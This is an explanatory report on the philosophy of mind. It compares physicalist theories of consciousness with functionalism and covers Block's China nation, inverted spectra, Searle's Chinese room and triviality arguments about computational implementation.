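# Physicalist theories of consciousness and the arguments against functionalism

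## What physicalism, functionalism and computationalism claim

Physicalist theories tie consciousness to particular physical stuff or processes. The main candidates are living tissue, electromagnetic fields and quantum states. The chief rival to these theories is functionalism, the view that a system is conscious because of what its states do and how they relate to one another, whatever the system is made of. The dispute goes back to the 1950s and 1960s, and its labels overlap, since most functionalists also call themselves physicalists. A philosopher can also reject the computational version of functionalism and still think that an ordinary digital computer might be conscious.

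"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like for the system to be in it, as there is something it is like to stub a toe or look at a patch of turquoise. The felt qualities of such experiences, like how the toe hurts or how the turquoise looks, are called qualia. Some philosophers use that word only for properties that are nonphysical and impossible to describe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* notes that people who deny qualia often mean to deny only those. Phenomenal consciousness differs from access consciousness, which a state has when the system can use its information for reasoning, report and action.

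The hard problem of consciousness, which the philosopher David Chalmers named in 1995, is the problem of why any physical process comes with experience at all. Explaining how a brain discriminates stimuli or controls behaviour is "easy" by comparison, because describing the mechanism fully explains it. *Qualia* (Kind, 2026) illustrates the difference with pain. Once physicists identify heat with the average kinetic energy of molecules, nothing about heat remains unexplained. If neuroscientists identified pain with the firing of C-fibres, a kind of nerve fibre, they would still have to explain why that firing hurts. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the hard problem from the mapping problem, which asks which kinds of physical or functional organization go with which experiences. Physicalists and functionalists can argue about the mapping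 problem while the hard problem remains unsolved for both.

### Physicalism in the broad and the narrow sense

In the broad sense, physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or fixed by the physical facts. On this view, a world exactly like ours down to the position of every particle would have the same mountains and the same headaches. Philosophers state this using the notion of supervenience. One set of properties supervenes on another when the first cannot differ without a difference in the second. A physical difference need not bring a mental one. Supervenience also comes in two strengths. A dualist may think that special laws of nature attach experiences to brains, and so agree that experience never varies independently of the brain in our world, but a physicalist has to say that it could not do so in any possible world.

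Physicalists disagree about how close the tie is, and the disagreement turns on the difference between types and tokens. A type is a kind of thing and a token is a single instance of it: this morning's headache is one token of the type pain. According to the type-identity theory, which U. T. Place and J. J. C. Smart defended in the 1950s, each type of mental state is one type of neural state. Token identity is a weaker claim. Each particular pain is some physical event or other, but your pain and an octopus's pain may be physical events of quite different kinds. Anyone who accepts multiple realizability, the claim that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems, will prefer the weaker claim. (Philosophers dispute how good the evidence for multiple realizability is.)

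Most functionalists take this weaker route, which keeps them within physicalism in the broad sense. Strictly, functionalism is neutral about physicalism, since a nonphysical state could in principle do what a brain state does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), it appeals to materialists because they expect that only physical states will turn out to be able to fill these roles. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* that even if dualism is true, the right computational organization might suffice for consciousness through a psychophysical law, as Chalmers has argued.

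The broad sense of "physicalist" does not separate the two camps, so this report uses a narrower one. From here on, a physicalist theory is one on which consciousness requires a particular physical substrate or process, and a pattern of organization is not enough. The substrate is the material, and the processes in it, that carries out a function or a computation. A theory is substrate-neutral if, according to it, any material with the right organization can support consciousness.

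### Pain, its role, and what fills the role

Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. In a common simplified definition, pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to cause a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be out of that state, anxiety, and wincing or moaning. This definition includes mental effects as well as behaviour, whereas behaviourists had tried to define pain by behaviour alone. Hilary Putnam objected to behaviourism by imagining "super-Spartans" who feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show it.

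The definition seems circular, because it explains one mental state by mentioning others. David Lewis, building on a technique of Frank Ramsey's, removed the circle by replacing every mental term with a variable:

$$\exists x\,\exists y\,\exists z\,\exists w\;\big(\text{injury tends to cause } x,\ \text{and } x \text{ tends to cause } y,\ z,\ w \text{ and wincing}\big)$$

Here $y$, $z$ and $w$ stand for the belief, the desire and the anxiety. A realistic version would include many more generalizations, including some about how those three states behave. A creature is in pain if it has states that fit the whole formula and is now in the one that takes the place of $x$. The formula contains terms for injury, wincing and causation, but none for neurons. If C-fibre firing takes the place of $x$ in humans and some silicon state does so in a Martian, both can be in pain.

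Functionalists disagree about which property pain is. Role functionalists identify it with the higher-level property of being in some state that fits the place of $x$. Realizer functionalists identify it with the state that fits that place, so on their view pain in humans is C-fibre firing. Stubenberg (2016), in *Notes to Neutral Monism*, names David Armstrong and David Lewis as the most prominent realizer functionalists. They used the functional description to find out which physical state pain is.

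On the realizer view, the human and the Martian are not literally in the same state, though much of functionalism's appeal was that they could be. The role view lets them share a state but makes it hard to see what pain causes. If C-fibre firing already fully explains the wince, the higher-level property of having some state in that role seems to contribute nothing to causing it. Philosophers call this the causal exclusion problem.

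The distinction matters for consciousness because in humans the role and the realizer always occur together. Ned Block, whose view Chandaria and colleagues discuss, argues that we therefore do not know whether consciousness depends on the role, the realizer, or both. Sophisticated computers look like candidates for consciousness if the role is what matters, but simple animals with nerve cells like ours look like better candidates if the realizer is. In the arguments that follow, "functionalism" means the role view unless otherwise specified, since the realizer view already allows the physical realizer to matter.

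Computational functionalism makes the still narrower claim that running the right computation is enough for consciousness. Putnam's early version modelled a mind on a machine table, a list of instructions of the form "if the machine is in state $S_i$ and receives input $I_j$, it goes into state $S_k$ and produces output $O_l$" (he preferred a version with probabilities). It identified mental states with states in the table. A functionalist need not accept that computation is enough. A biological functionalist may hold that the role of pain includes acting on hormones and mobilizing the body for survival, and that manipulating data does neither.

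People sometimes defend the computational view by citing the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine (an idealized digital computer) can compute anything that a step-by-step procedure can compute. Because the thesis is about procedures, it doesn't settle whether the brain's activity is computable. Chandaria and colleagues list three further claims that a defender needs: that the relevant brain activity is computable in principle, that real hardware could carry out the computation in a feasible time, and that doing so preserves whatever functional organization mental states depend on. Physicalist theorists mostly attack the third claim, since a machine could perfectly predict what a brain will do and still feel nothing.

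### Where the two camps part

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed describing any information-processing system at three levels. The first, which he called computational, specifies which outputs go with which inputs. The second is the algorithm, the step-by-step method for getting from input to output. The third is the implementation, the physical medium that carries out the algorithm. For example, bubble sort and merge sort are different algorithms for sorting a list of names, and either a laptop or a clerk with index cards can carry out both.

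Marr's name for the first level, "computational", can mislead. Computational functionalism is usually a claim about the second, algorithmic level, since most of its defenders think that how a system gets from input to output matters as well as what the output is. Campero and colleagues find a first-level version in Alan Turing's suggestion that the right conversational behaviour is sufficient for intelligence.

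Chandaria and colleagues treat each level as a blurred version of the one below it, and their notation allows an exact statement of the dispute. Let $s$ be a complete physical description of a system, and let $g(s)$ be the algorithm that a system of that description runs. Many different descriptions share one algorithm, which is multiple realizability at this level. Now add a function $E(s)$ for the experience, if any, that the system has. The positions then come out as follows, for any two systems $s$ and $s'$:

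- Physicalism in the broad sense: if $s = s'$, then $E(s) = E(s')$.
- Computational functionalism: if $g(s) = g(s')$, then $E(s) = E(s')$.
- A physicalist theory in the narrow sense: for some $s$ and $s'$, $g(s) = g(s')$ but $E(s) \neq E(s')$, and the theory names the physical feature that makes the difference.

If systems that run the same algorithm have the same experience, then physically identical systems do too, because they run the same algorithm. Physicalists add that physically identical systems have the same experience in every possible world. The dispute is only about whether two systems that match at Marr's second level, the algorithm, can differ in experience because of something at the third, the physical implementation. All of this assumes that a physical description settles which algorithm a system runs, which some philosophers deny.

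The last clause of the third line is needed because denying computational functionalism does not by itself amount to a physicalist theory. What the algorithm lacks might be a soul, or a function too fine-grained for it to capture. Multiple realizability does not establish functionalism either. A heart can be made of muscle, plastic or titanium, but it does not follow that one could be made of smoke. Similarly, a physicalist can accept that consciousness can be realized in several materials while denying that it can be realized in every material.

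Marr's levels also weaken a famous argument by John Searle. Searle observed that a simulated hurricane makes nothing wet, and asked why a simulated brain should be conscious. But a simulated pocket calculator really does add. A hurricane depends on water and wind, which are at the third level and which a simulation leaves out. Addition depends only on the upper two levels, so a simulation preserves it. The two camps disagree about whether consciousness is like the hurricane or like addition, and Searle assumes it is like the hurricane. Chandaria and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which seems right.

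The line between functionalism and physicalist theories is less sharp in practice than their definitions suggest. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru, for example, defend a "biological computationalism" on which brain processes at every scale, from ion channels to whole-brain rhythms, are so tightly coupled that the algorithm cannot be separated from its physical medium. They still allow that a non-biological system might compute in this way. If a functionalist keeps adding physical detail to the functional description and a physicalist keeps loosening the requirements on the material, their positions end up very close.

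### Russellian monism

Some theorists who locate consciousness in fields or quantum states also accept Russellian monism, a view about the nature of physical things that goes back to Bertrand Russell. Physicists describe mass by what it does, which is to make a body resist acceleration and attract other bodies. Chalmers, whom Stubenberg quotes, remarks that this gives us the role of mass but not the property that plays the role. Russellian monists generalize the point, holding that physics describes only structure and dynamics, that hidden properties have this structure, and that these properties at least partly make up consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* calls them quiddities. On the panpsychist version, as PhilPapers' *Russellian monism* explains, the hidden properties are themselves experiential, while on the panprotopsychist version they are not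 experiential but form conscious states in the right combination.

The view appeals to field theorists, who hold that a feeling is an electromagnetic field. That claim is odd if a field is only a pattern of forces on charged particles, but less odd if the feeling is what the field is in itself and the forces are what it does. Philosophers dispute whether the view still counts as physicalism. Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Physicalism and Protophenomenal Properties*, recognize a physicalist variety. One argument for it is that the hidden properties ground the whole physical world as well as experience, and so are not added just to explain minds. Morris (2016), in *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables*, replies that these properties can still be tailored to experience in a way physicalists should find objectionable.

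Russellian monism does not by itself determine which systems are conscious. Even if every electron has an inner nature, something must still explain why a brain has one unified experience and a rock presumably has none. A Russellian monist can give either a functionalist or a physicalist explanation. Russellian monism also differs from the ordinary biological view. Campero and colleagues imagine someone who thinks a perfect silicon duplicate of a human would not be conscious because it lacks the intrinsic nature of carbon. They suggest that this view belongs with panpsychism. Defenders of the biological view are more likely to say that carbon is a better building material because it forms stronger bonds and oxidizes to gases, whereas silicon oxidizes to solid silica.

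### Rejecting functionalism without ruling out digital minds

The claim that consciousness is more than computation does not imply that no computer could be conscious, nor does the second claim imply the first. Someone could hold that consciousness requires a certain kind of computation, and that this computation must be analog, with physical magnitudes that vary along with what they represent. That person would be a computational functionalist who denies that any digital machine can be conscious. Someone else could hold that consciousness also depends on physical timing, and still accept that a digital machine could be conscious. Derek Shiller asks what would happen to an experience if someone paused the computation halfway through for a thousand years. The abstract algorithm is the same with or without the pause, so anyone who thinks the pause would destroy the experience has to add a condition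 that the algorithm does not contain. A digital machine that runs at a reasonable speed could meet that condition.

Campero and colleagues use this point to classify fourteen objections by Marr's level and by degree of force, from 1 to 3. Degree 1 objections count against computational functionalism without ruling out digital consciousness. Digital consciousness would face serious practical obstacles if a degree 2 objection were correct, and would be impossible if a degree 3 objection were correct.

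| Level | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output | none | consciousness takes too much computation to be feasible | human insight outruns any formal system; chaotic coupling of brain, body and world is not computable |
| Algorithm | machine architecture; physical time | representations need a user to interpret them | analog processing |
| Physical implementation | computation depends on what would have happened, experience on what does; life as fundamental; quantum properties | biological complexity | integrated information; splitting one computer into two; electromagnetic fields |

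Seven of the fourteen objections fall in the bottom row, where the physicalist theories are, and only three of those have the highest degree of force. The four authors stress that the placements depend on how one reads each objection, and they disagree about which objections succeed. Enactivism, the family of views on which mind depends on a living body's engagement with its surroundings, could go in any row. If consciousness needs quantum computation, the degree of the quantum objection depends on whether a quantum computer counts as a digital machine. The objection stays at degree 1 if it does and probably moves to degree 3 if it does not.

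## The cases of absent and inverted experience

According to functionalists, two systems with the same functional organization have the same experiences. Since the early 1970s, critics have tried to describe pairs of systems for which this seems false. In cases of absent qualia, one system has experiences and the other has none. In cases of inverted qualia, both have experiences, but different ones. Nobody has built such a pair, so the arguments depend on what we can imagine and on how reliable imagination is as a guide to what is possible.

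### The nation of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block begins with a robot whose body looks like yours but whose head is hollow. Nerves from its sense organs switch on lamps inside the head, and buttons there drive the nerves to its muscles. A card on the wall shows a letter, which stands for the current state in a machine table that describes you. A crowd of little men works the buttons and changes the card. One man's only job is to wait until the card shows G and lamp 17 comes on, then press button 191 and change the card to M. None of the men needs to know what the robot is doing, yet together they carry out every line of the table.

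Block then replaces the men with the people of China, whom he put at a billion. Each citizen has a two-way radio, and satellites visible from the whole country display the letter. The system runs for an hour. That is long enough, because a system's functional organization includes what it would have done with other inputs or in other states. Citizens whose turn never comes still contribute by standing ready. Block's argument then runs as follows:

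1. If machine functionalism is true, a felt state $Q$, such as a particular pain, is identical to some machine-table state $S_Q$.
2. The nation of China could be in $S_Q$.
3. There is nothing it is like to be the nation of China, so the nation is not in $Q$.
4. Therefore $Q$ is not identical to $S_Q$, and machine functionalism is false.

Block claims only that there is prima facie doubt that the nation feels anything, and that this doubt stands until somebody answers it. He points out that any doubt about the nation's experience is also a doubt that $Q$ is $S_Q$.

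Some critics object that the nation could not be in your state because it would work far too slowly. Block asks them to imagine aliens who seem almost motionless to us but can be seen chatting on time-lapse film. Their slowness would be no reason to deny them minds. In any case, the argument requires only a system that is possible in principle.

Hilary Putnam had tried to exclude such systems by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can have parts that are themselves organized so as to feel pain. This was supposed to rule out swarms of bees. In Block's counterexample, you settle in a region of space where tiny people fly ships that imitate electrons and protons. You eat the local food, and after a few years you consist mostly of ships. Your synapses work as they always did, and it seems clear that you would still feel pain. The nation must therefore look mindless for some reason other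 than being made of creatures with minds. Block suggests that we doubt it has experiences because it lacks our psychology and our neurophysiology, and he considers that a reasonable ground for doubt.

### Too liberal or too chauvinistic

A functionalist could respond by requiring a closer match to human beings. Block distinguishes functionalists who define mental states by common-sense platitudes from "psychofunctionalists", who define them by the causal roles that scientific psychology discovers, including those of unconscious processes. A psychofunctionalist can deny that the hollow-headed robot has a mind, because the little men don't process information as we do.

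Suppose we meet Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and argue with our philosophers. Psychologists find that Martian brains rely on memory wherever ours rely on computation, and differ from ours in every other such design choice. A theory tied to human psychology implies that the Martians have no beliefs or desires. Block calls a theory liberal if it ascribes minds to things that lack them, and chauvinistic if it denies minds to things that have them. Functionalists had accused the identity theory of chauvinism for tying pain to brains, but Block thinks functionalists can avoid liberalism only by becoming chauvinists themselves.

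The same dilemma arises over inputs and outputs. If a functionalist describes outputs as movements of arms and legs, the theory excludes snake-like creatures with minds. If the functionalist describes them as neural impulses, it excludes machines. But if anything can count as an input or output when it stands in the right relations, a rich enough hobbyist could manipulate the economy of Bolivia until its credits and debits copied his own functional organization. Block takes it as given that the economy would not thereby have mental states. He doubts that any description is specific enough to exclude the economy and general enough to include every creature with a mind, though he calls this a burden-of-proof argument and not a refutation. He allows that a "universal psychology" covering all creatures with minds could solve the problem, but he sees no way of telling whether one is possible.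 Physicalists need something similar, since a theory that requires human neurons also excludes the Martians.

Psychofunctionalism accounts for beliefs better than it accounts for qualia. If the people of China copied all of human psychology, Block would accept that the nation remembers and believes things, since every psychological theory true of us would be true of it. He sees no such reason to grant it qualia. Experiments on how loudness varies with the amplitude of a sound, for example, would give the same results even if the subject's qualia were inverted or missing. He tentatively suggests that qualia depend on the physiological or physico-chemical nature of our information processing, which outlines a physicalist theory in the narrow sense.

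### Believing in a pain that is not there

Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that absent qualia are impossible. Suppose the nation copies your functional organization while you have a headache. If beliefs depend only on functional organization, the nation believes that it has a headache, and it came to believe this by the same steps as you. If it could still feel nothing, your own belief would be no better grounded than the nation's, and you could not know that you had a headache. But you do know, so anything with all your beliefs about your experiences must have experiences.

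Block answers a simpler version of this argument, which assumes that nobody can be mistaken about being in pain. He thinks people can be mistaken. If they can't, a critic can reverse the argument and say that because the nation feels no pain, it does not really believe that it is in pain, so functionalism fails for belief as well as for qualia.

The version about knowledge needs a different answer. A physicalist can say that your headache causes your belief, while in the nation an unfelt state causes the same belief. Similarly, a coin can work a vending machine even if a metal slug would work it too. On this view, you know about your pain because the pain produces the belief, much as you know about a tree because the tree produces your perception of it. But your introspective belief would have been the same if an unfelt state had produced it. Anyone who thinks we know our own pains more securely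 than we know trees will find this hard to accept.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Qualia*, even if Shoemaker is right, he has shown only that having some experience or other is a functional matter. What that experience is like might still depend on something else. Shoemaker himself accepted that inverted qualia are possible.

### The inverted spectrum

Block and Fodor (1972), in *What Psychological States are Not*, used inversion against the view that each type of mental state is a machine-table state. In their example, two people call tomatoes red and grass green and sort paint samples identically, but tomatoes look to one as grass looks to the other. When both look at a tomato, they are in the same machine-table state but have different experiences. Block and Fodor think that how a state feels is part of what makes it the type of state it is, so nothing counts as pain unless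 it feels like pain. If so, the machine table leaves out something essential about mental states.

Block and Fodor called the possibility of inverted experience only a prima facie objection to functionalism, and they offered functionalists two replies. The first is that the laws of nature may rule inversion out, because anything that altered how a state feels would also alter what it does. The second is that inversion is possible but irrelevant to psychology, since we would probably go on calling them all pains if everybody's pains turned out to feel somewhat different. But the second reply applies equally to a state that plays the role of pain and feels like nothing, and they found it unacceptable that someone who feels nothing could be in pain.

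Block later described how an inversion might come about. In his example, a surgeon puts colour-inverting lenses into the eyes of one of two identical twins at birth. Both twins learn to call tomatoes red, and at twenty-one they are functionally alike, though there is some evidence that their experiences differ. Beliefs do not seem to allow this kind of inversion. If one person believes $p$ and rejects $q$ while another does the reverse, it seems that some possible situation would reveal the difference in their behaviour.

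Critics of the argument deny that the twins would be functionally alike, because human colour space is asymmetrical. The most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark. Darkened yellow turns into brown, which looks like a different colour, whereas darkened blue still looks blue. A person with yellow and blue swapped would therefore group shades and judge their lightness differently from other people, which would make the swap detectable. Swapping red with green avoids these two asymmetries but may run into others, such as unequal numbers of distinguishable shades between neighbouring hues. Bernard Harrison and C. L. Hardin, among others, give reasons to doubt that an undetectable inversion is conceivable.

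These asymmetries are facts about human vision, but functionalism is a claim about every possible system, so a defender of inversion needs only one possible species whose colours form a symmetrical arrangement. The functionalist can reply that two members of this species who match in speech, belief and behaviour may still differ in the details of their processing, just as two computers can both multiply any two numbers correctly while running different programs. If every inversion involves some such difference, functionalism survives, but it needs a functional description so detailed that it may be hard to distinguish from a description of the physiology.

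### The Chinese room

John Searle's case is about understanding rather than experience. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which is meaningless to him. He follows rules in English for which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in. People outside take the symbols to be questions and answers, and conclude that somebody in the room speaks Chinese. By following the rules, Searle runs a program, but he still understands no Chinese. He infers that running a program is never sufficient for understanding.

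Searle's target is intentionality, the property of being about something, as a belief about rain is about rain. The systems reply, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains it, is that Searle is only one component of the system that runs the program, along with the rulebook and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system can understand Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, and he would still understand no Chinese. A defender of the systems reply will say that his head would then contain two subjects, one of whom understands Chinese. This sounds strange, but Searle needs an argument against it, since he can't detect the second subject's understanding by checking his own.

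The 1980 paper does not address consciousness, though Searle later applied the case to it. That application needs the further premise that running the program produces no experience beyond what the man in the room already has. Adding only that real understanding requires consciousness would not be enough, because a system might fail to understand the symbols and still have experiences, just as a tourist who understands no Chinese is fully conscious. The man is poorly placed to judge whether the further premise is true. He can find out whether he understands Chinese by trying to read it, but if the whole system had experiences of its own, he would have no more access to them than a citizen of China has to the nation's headache in Block's example. When applied to consciousness, the Chinese room therefore depends on the same kind of premise as Block's argument, that a certain large and peculiar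 system feels nothing.

### Intuitions about strange systems

Many people find that premise obvious, and several functionalists have tried to explain why it would seem obvious even if it were false. William Lycan attributes this to our size. A creature as small as a neuron, wandering inside a human head, might be quite sure that nothing there was conscious, and we are in the same position with respect to the nation of China.

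Paul and Patricia Churchland objected to Block's numbers. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they argued that an adequate machine table for a mind would need at least $10^{30{,}000{,}000}$ little men, and that nobody can form a trustworthy intuition about a crowd of that size. Such figures arise because a machine table has a separate line for every combination of total state and input, and even 100 million on–off switches have $2^{100{,}000{,}000}$ joint settings, or about $10^{30{,}000{,}000}$.

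Many retellings of the case, including the one in *Qualia*, avoid this explosion by having each citizen imitate a single neuron. A human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so this version would need roughly ten times the population of the Earth. But Block remarks in a note that intuition seems to falter on the neuron-by-neuron version, which would share our psychological mechanisms. His case is therefore clearest in the version whose true scale we cannot imagine, rather than the one we can more or less picture. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* gives the natural reply that the fantasy is unrealistic but intelligible, so it is fair to ask whether the system would have mental states like ours. The question is fair, but our first reaction to it may still be poor evidence.

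Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, makes a similar complaint about the Chinese room. Readers picture a man leafing through a thick book and handing out an answer every few minutes. Language models that can pass undemanding versions of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, execute hundreds of trillions of instructions on complex inputs, and Searle would need tens of thousands of lifetimes to do as much by hand. If the book were instead a list with one page for every possible five minutes of Chinese input, it would have about $10^{1000}$ pages. Schwitzgebel does not conclude that the room understands. He concludes that intuitions formed on familiar cases give us no good reason to be confident either way. (Most functionalists would happily deny understanding to the list, since looking up an answer is nothing like how a Chinese speaker arrives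 at one.)

Block anticipated part of this. He admits that it is no more intuitive for a brain to have qualia than for a crowd of little men to have them. But he says we know that we have both brains and qualia, so we can ignore the oddity in our own case. He also observes that the crowd was designed to imitate us, which already explains why the robot winces.

Schwitzgebel bases on this last point what he thinks may be the best argument for scepticism about machines that behave very much like us. A viceroy butterfly has the wing pattern of the toxic monarch because predators avoid monarchs, so anyone who knows this can't infer from its wings that it is toxic. Likewise, if we know that a system produces humanlike sentences because someone built it to resemble human speakers, the sentences are weak evidence of experience. Schwitzgebel applies this to language models trained to reproduce human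 text, but he is less confident where later training rewards being right over sounding human. We can accept the argument without deciding whether a nation or a room has experiences. Its conclusion is modest, because a mimic may still have the feature it mimics, just as some viceroys may be toxic.

### From what is conceivable to what is actual

Even if we can coherently conceive of the nation of China without experience, such a nation may not be possible. A man who has lost his memory can coherently suppose that he is not the person named in his passport, but if he is that person, he could not have been anybody else. Brian Loar defended physicalism in a similar way. He granted that zombies, which are exact physical duplicates of conscious people that lack all experience, are conceivable, but he denied that they are possible.

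Physicalists who reject functionalism can imagine a functional duplicate without qualia, but they can imagine a zombie just as easily, and they are committed to saying that zombies are impossible. If imagination proves nothing about zombies, they need another reason to trust it about the nation of China. The same problem arises for inverted qualia, and according to *Qualia* nobody has given a convincing argument that functional and physical duplicates differ in the relevant way. Dualists do not have this problem because they accept that zombies are possible. The physicalist's best reason is probably the one Block gives, that the nation differs from us physically in ways that might matter. But that is a hypothesis about what experience depends on, and imagining the nation without qualia does not confirm it.

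The cases do support a claim about concepts, namely that a complete description of what a system's states do seems to leave open whether the system feels anything. Functionalists can accept this, just as someone who identifies water with H₂O can accept that the word "water" does not mean "H₂O". Whether a real population or machine with our functional organization would have our experiences depends on how experience is tied to physical things in the actual world. Block and Fodor recommended waiting for evidence on inversion.

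Block's rule is to reject a doctrine with an absurd consequence if nobody can explain the absurdity away and there is no good independent reason to believe the doctrine. In 1978 he thought functionalists had no such reason. David Chalmers later tried to supply one with his thought experiments about fading and dancing qualia, in which silicon parts gradually replace a person's neurons.

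## Whether there is a fact about which computation a system runs

An electronic gate has two input wires and one output wire, and its output voltage is high only when both inputs are high. The gate computes AND if high voltage stands for 1 and low voltage for 0, but the same gate computes OR if high stands for 0 and low for 1.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With high = 1 | With high = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
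| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The gate behaves the same whichever convention an engineer picks. Some philosophers conclude from cases like this that there is no fact about which computation a physical system runs. Block's argument assumed that the nation of China could run a person's machine table, but if these philosophers are right, even a brain runs a particular computation only under someone's description of it. Computational functionalists would then have nothing definite to identify with consciousness.

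The gate alone is a weak objection. Both readings describe the same pattern, in which one value appears at the output only when both inputs have it. If experience depends on the pattern, it doesn't matter which value people call 1. The same answer applies to an example in Gamez's *Computation Theories of Consciousness*, in which 24 bits of computer memory change. The bits change from "red" to "sun" if they are read as three eight-bit characters, and from "ruin" to "raid" if they are read as four six-bit characters in another code. The voltages change in the same way under both readings.

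Percy (2024), in *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, describes a circuit with two inputs and two outputs. Output A is high when exactly one input is high, and output B is high when both are. Someone who reads only A has an XOR gate, someone who reads only B has an AND gate, and someone who reads both has a device that adds two binary digits, with B as the carry. Swapping labels cannot turn XOR into AND, because XOR gives each of its answers in two of the four cases, while AND gives one answer in three cases and the other in one. The system's boundary is also open to choice. If a laptop displays a sum and a robot reads the answer aloud to a blind user, the computation that matters to the user includes the robot.

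A functionalist can say that the circuit runs all three computations, just as a house contains both a kitchen and a ground floor. Three computations are not a problem for functionalism, but it would be a problem if every object ran every computation.

### Putnam's rock

Hilary Putnam argued for roughly that conclusion in *Representation and Reality* (1988). His argument starts with an automaton that has no inputs and only two states, A and B, between which it alternates. Over seven steps it goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. To find this run in a rock, we proceed as follows:

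1. Take the rock's complete physical state at seven moments a minute apart, and call these states $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_7$.
2. Note that all seven differ. Light and gravity from constantly changing sources affect the rock, so it never returns to exactly the same state.
3. Stipulate that the rock is "in A" whenever it is in $s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$, and "in B" whenever it is in $s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$.
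4. Observe that the rock now passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. Given its surroundings, the laws of physics take it from each state to the next, so its being in A causes it to be in B.

Nothing here depends on the automaton having two states. For any run $q_1, q_2, \dots, q_n$ of any finite automaton, the mapping

$$f(s_i) = q_i$$

turns the rock's history into that run. No state gets two labels, because no $s_i$ occurs twice, and a longer run needs only closer moments. The argument relies on what *Computation in Context* (2024) calls the simple mapping account, on which a system implements an automaton if some mapping makes the system's changes of state mirror the automaton's.

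John Searle argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the program's structure. He concluded that people assign computation to an object, so physicists could not discover it there.

### The popcorn and the person in pain

Johnson (2017), in *Against Functionalism*, applies the point to suffering. Shake a bag of popcorn. Under one mapping, the moving kernels simulate a person being tortured, and under other mappings they simulate nothing of the kind. Did you torture anyone? Johnson thinks a computationalist can give no clear answer. His argument comes to this:

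1. Whether a system is in pain does not depend on how anyone interprets it.
2. Which computation a system runs does depend on how someone interprets it.
3. Therefore being in pain is not a matter of running a computation.

Johnson was writing against Brian Tomasik, who accepts the second premise and rejects the first. Tomasik thinks that "conscious", like "alive" or "table", is a word whose boundaries we partly decide. Johnson replies that people who take this view have no way to settle who suffers, and he points to two computationalists who disagree about whether nonhuman animals suffer.

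Most participants accept the first premise, that consciousness is observer-independent. Percy gives two reasons. First, if interpretation fixed the facts about consciousness, I could make you unconscious by redescribing you. Second, interpreters are conscious, so an account of consciousness that appealed to them would presuppose what it was meant to explain. A biologist can say that a cell computes something relative to a scientist's interests, but the scientist's own experience can't be relative in that way.

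The dispute is therefore mainly about the second premise. Johnson supports it with Gordon McCabe's argument that many exact electronic states of a computer's memory correspond to each logical state, and that the logical states represent numbers only under an interpretation. The first claim gives the premise little support, because many arrangements of molecules also share one temperature, and temperature is not a matter of interpretation. The second claim counts against theories on which consciousness depends on what a computer's states mean to its users, but it leaves open whether the machine has some causal pattern regardless of what its states mean.

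### Conditions on implementation

Most defenders of computationalism concede that the simple mapping account would make computation trivial, and they respond by adding conditions. *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered* reports that a dozen authors do this. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, adds two conditions. First, the mapping must cover what would have happened in other circumstances, whereas Putnam's covers only what the rock actually did. If the automaton has two further states, C and D, which also alternate, the rock must have physical states that would have alternated in the same way had it been in them. Second, the transitions must be reliable. On a cloudier day the rock would have been in a state that is not on Putnam's list, and his mapping does not specify what should follow.

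Chalmers admits that requiring the right transitions from every starting state is, on its own, too easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, which never repeats a state, and a dial that stays wherever it is set. We can map "dial at 2, clock at 5" to the state the automaton would reach five steps after starting in its second state, and map every other combination the same way. The object then meets the condition, even though it does nothing that resembles thinking.

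For his second condition, which is structural, he models a mind as a combinatorial-state automaton, whose total state consists of many separate sub-states. Each sub-state must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and the next state of each part must depend on the other parts in the way the automaton specifies. An automaton with ten on-off parts has 1,024 total states, and the physical system must be set up to move from each one to the correct next state. Putnam's rock went through only seven states, with six transitions, whereas a model of a brain would have billions of parts. Gamez rejects the proposal. He holds that theories based on simple automata lead to panpsychism, that those based on combinatorial automata fail, and that nobody can test computational theories of consciousness on brains without a workable theory of implementation.

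Even if Chalmers's conditions exclude rocks, they don't guarantee that a system runs only one computation. Oron Shagrir uses the example of a gate with three voltage levels. Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. If high counts as 1 and the other two levels count as 0, the gate computes AND. If medium also counts as 1, it computes OR. Both readings are correct for all nine pairs of inputs, so both pass the counterfactual test. When both inputs are medium, the same event counts as "0, 0 → 0" on the first reading and "1, 1 → 1" on the second. According to Shagrir (2012), in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, the laws of nature permit systems that implement several complex automata at once, even on the theories of implementation designed to block Putnam's argument. If implementing the right automaton is enough for a mind, such a system might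 have two minds. A functionalist could accept this strange result, which is far less damaging than a mind in every rock.

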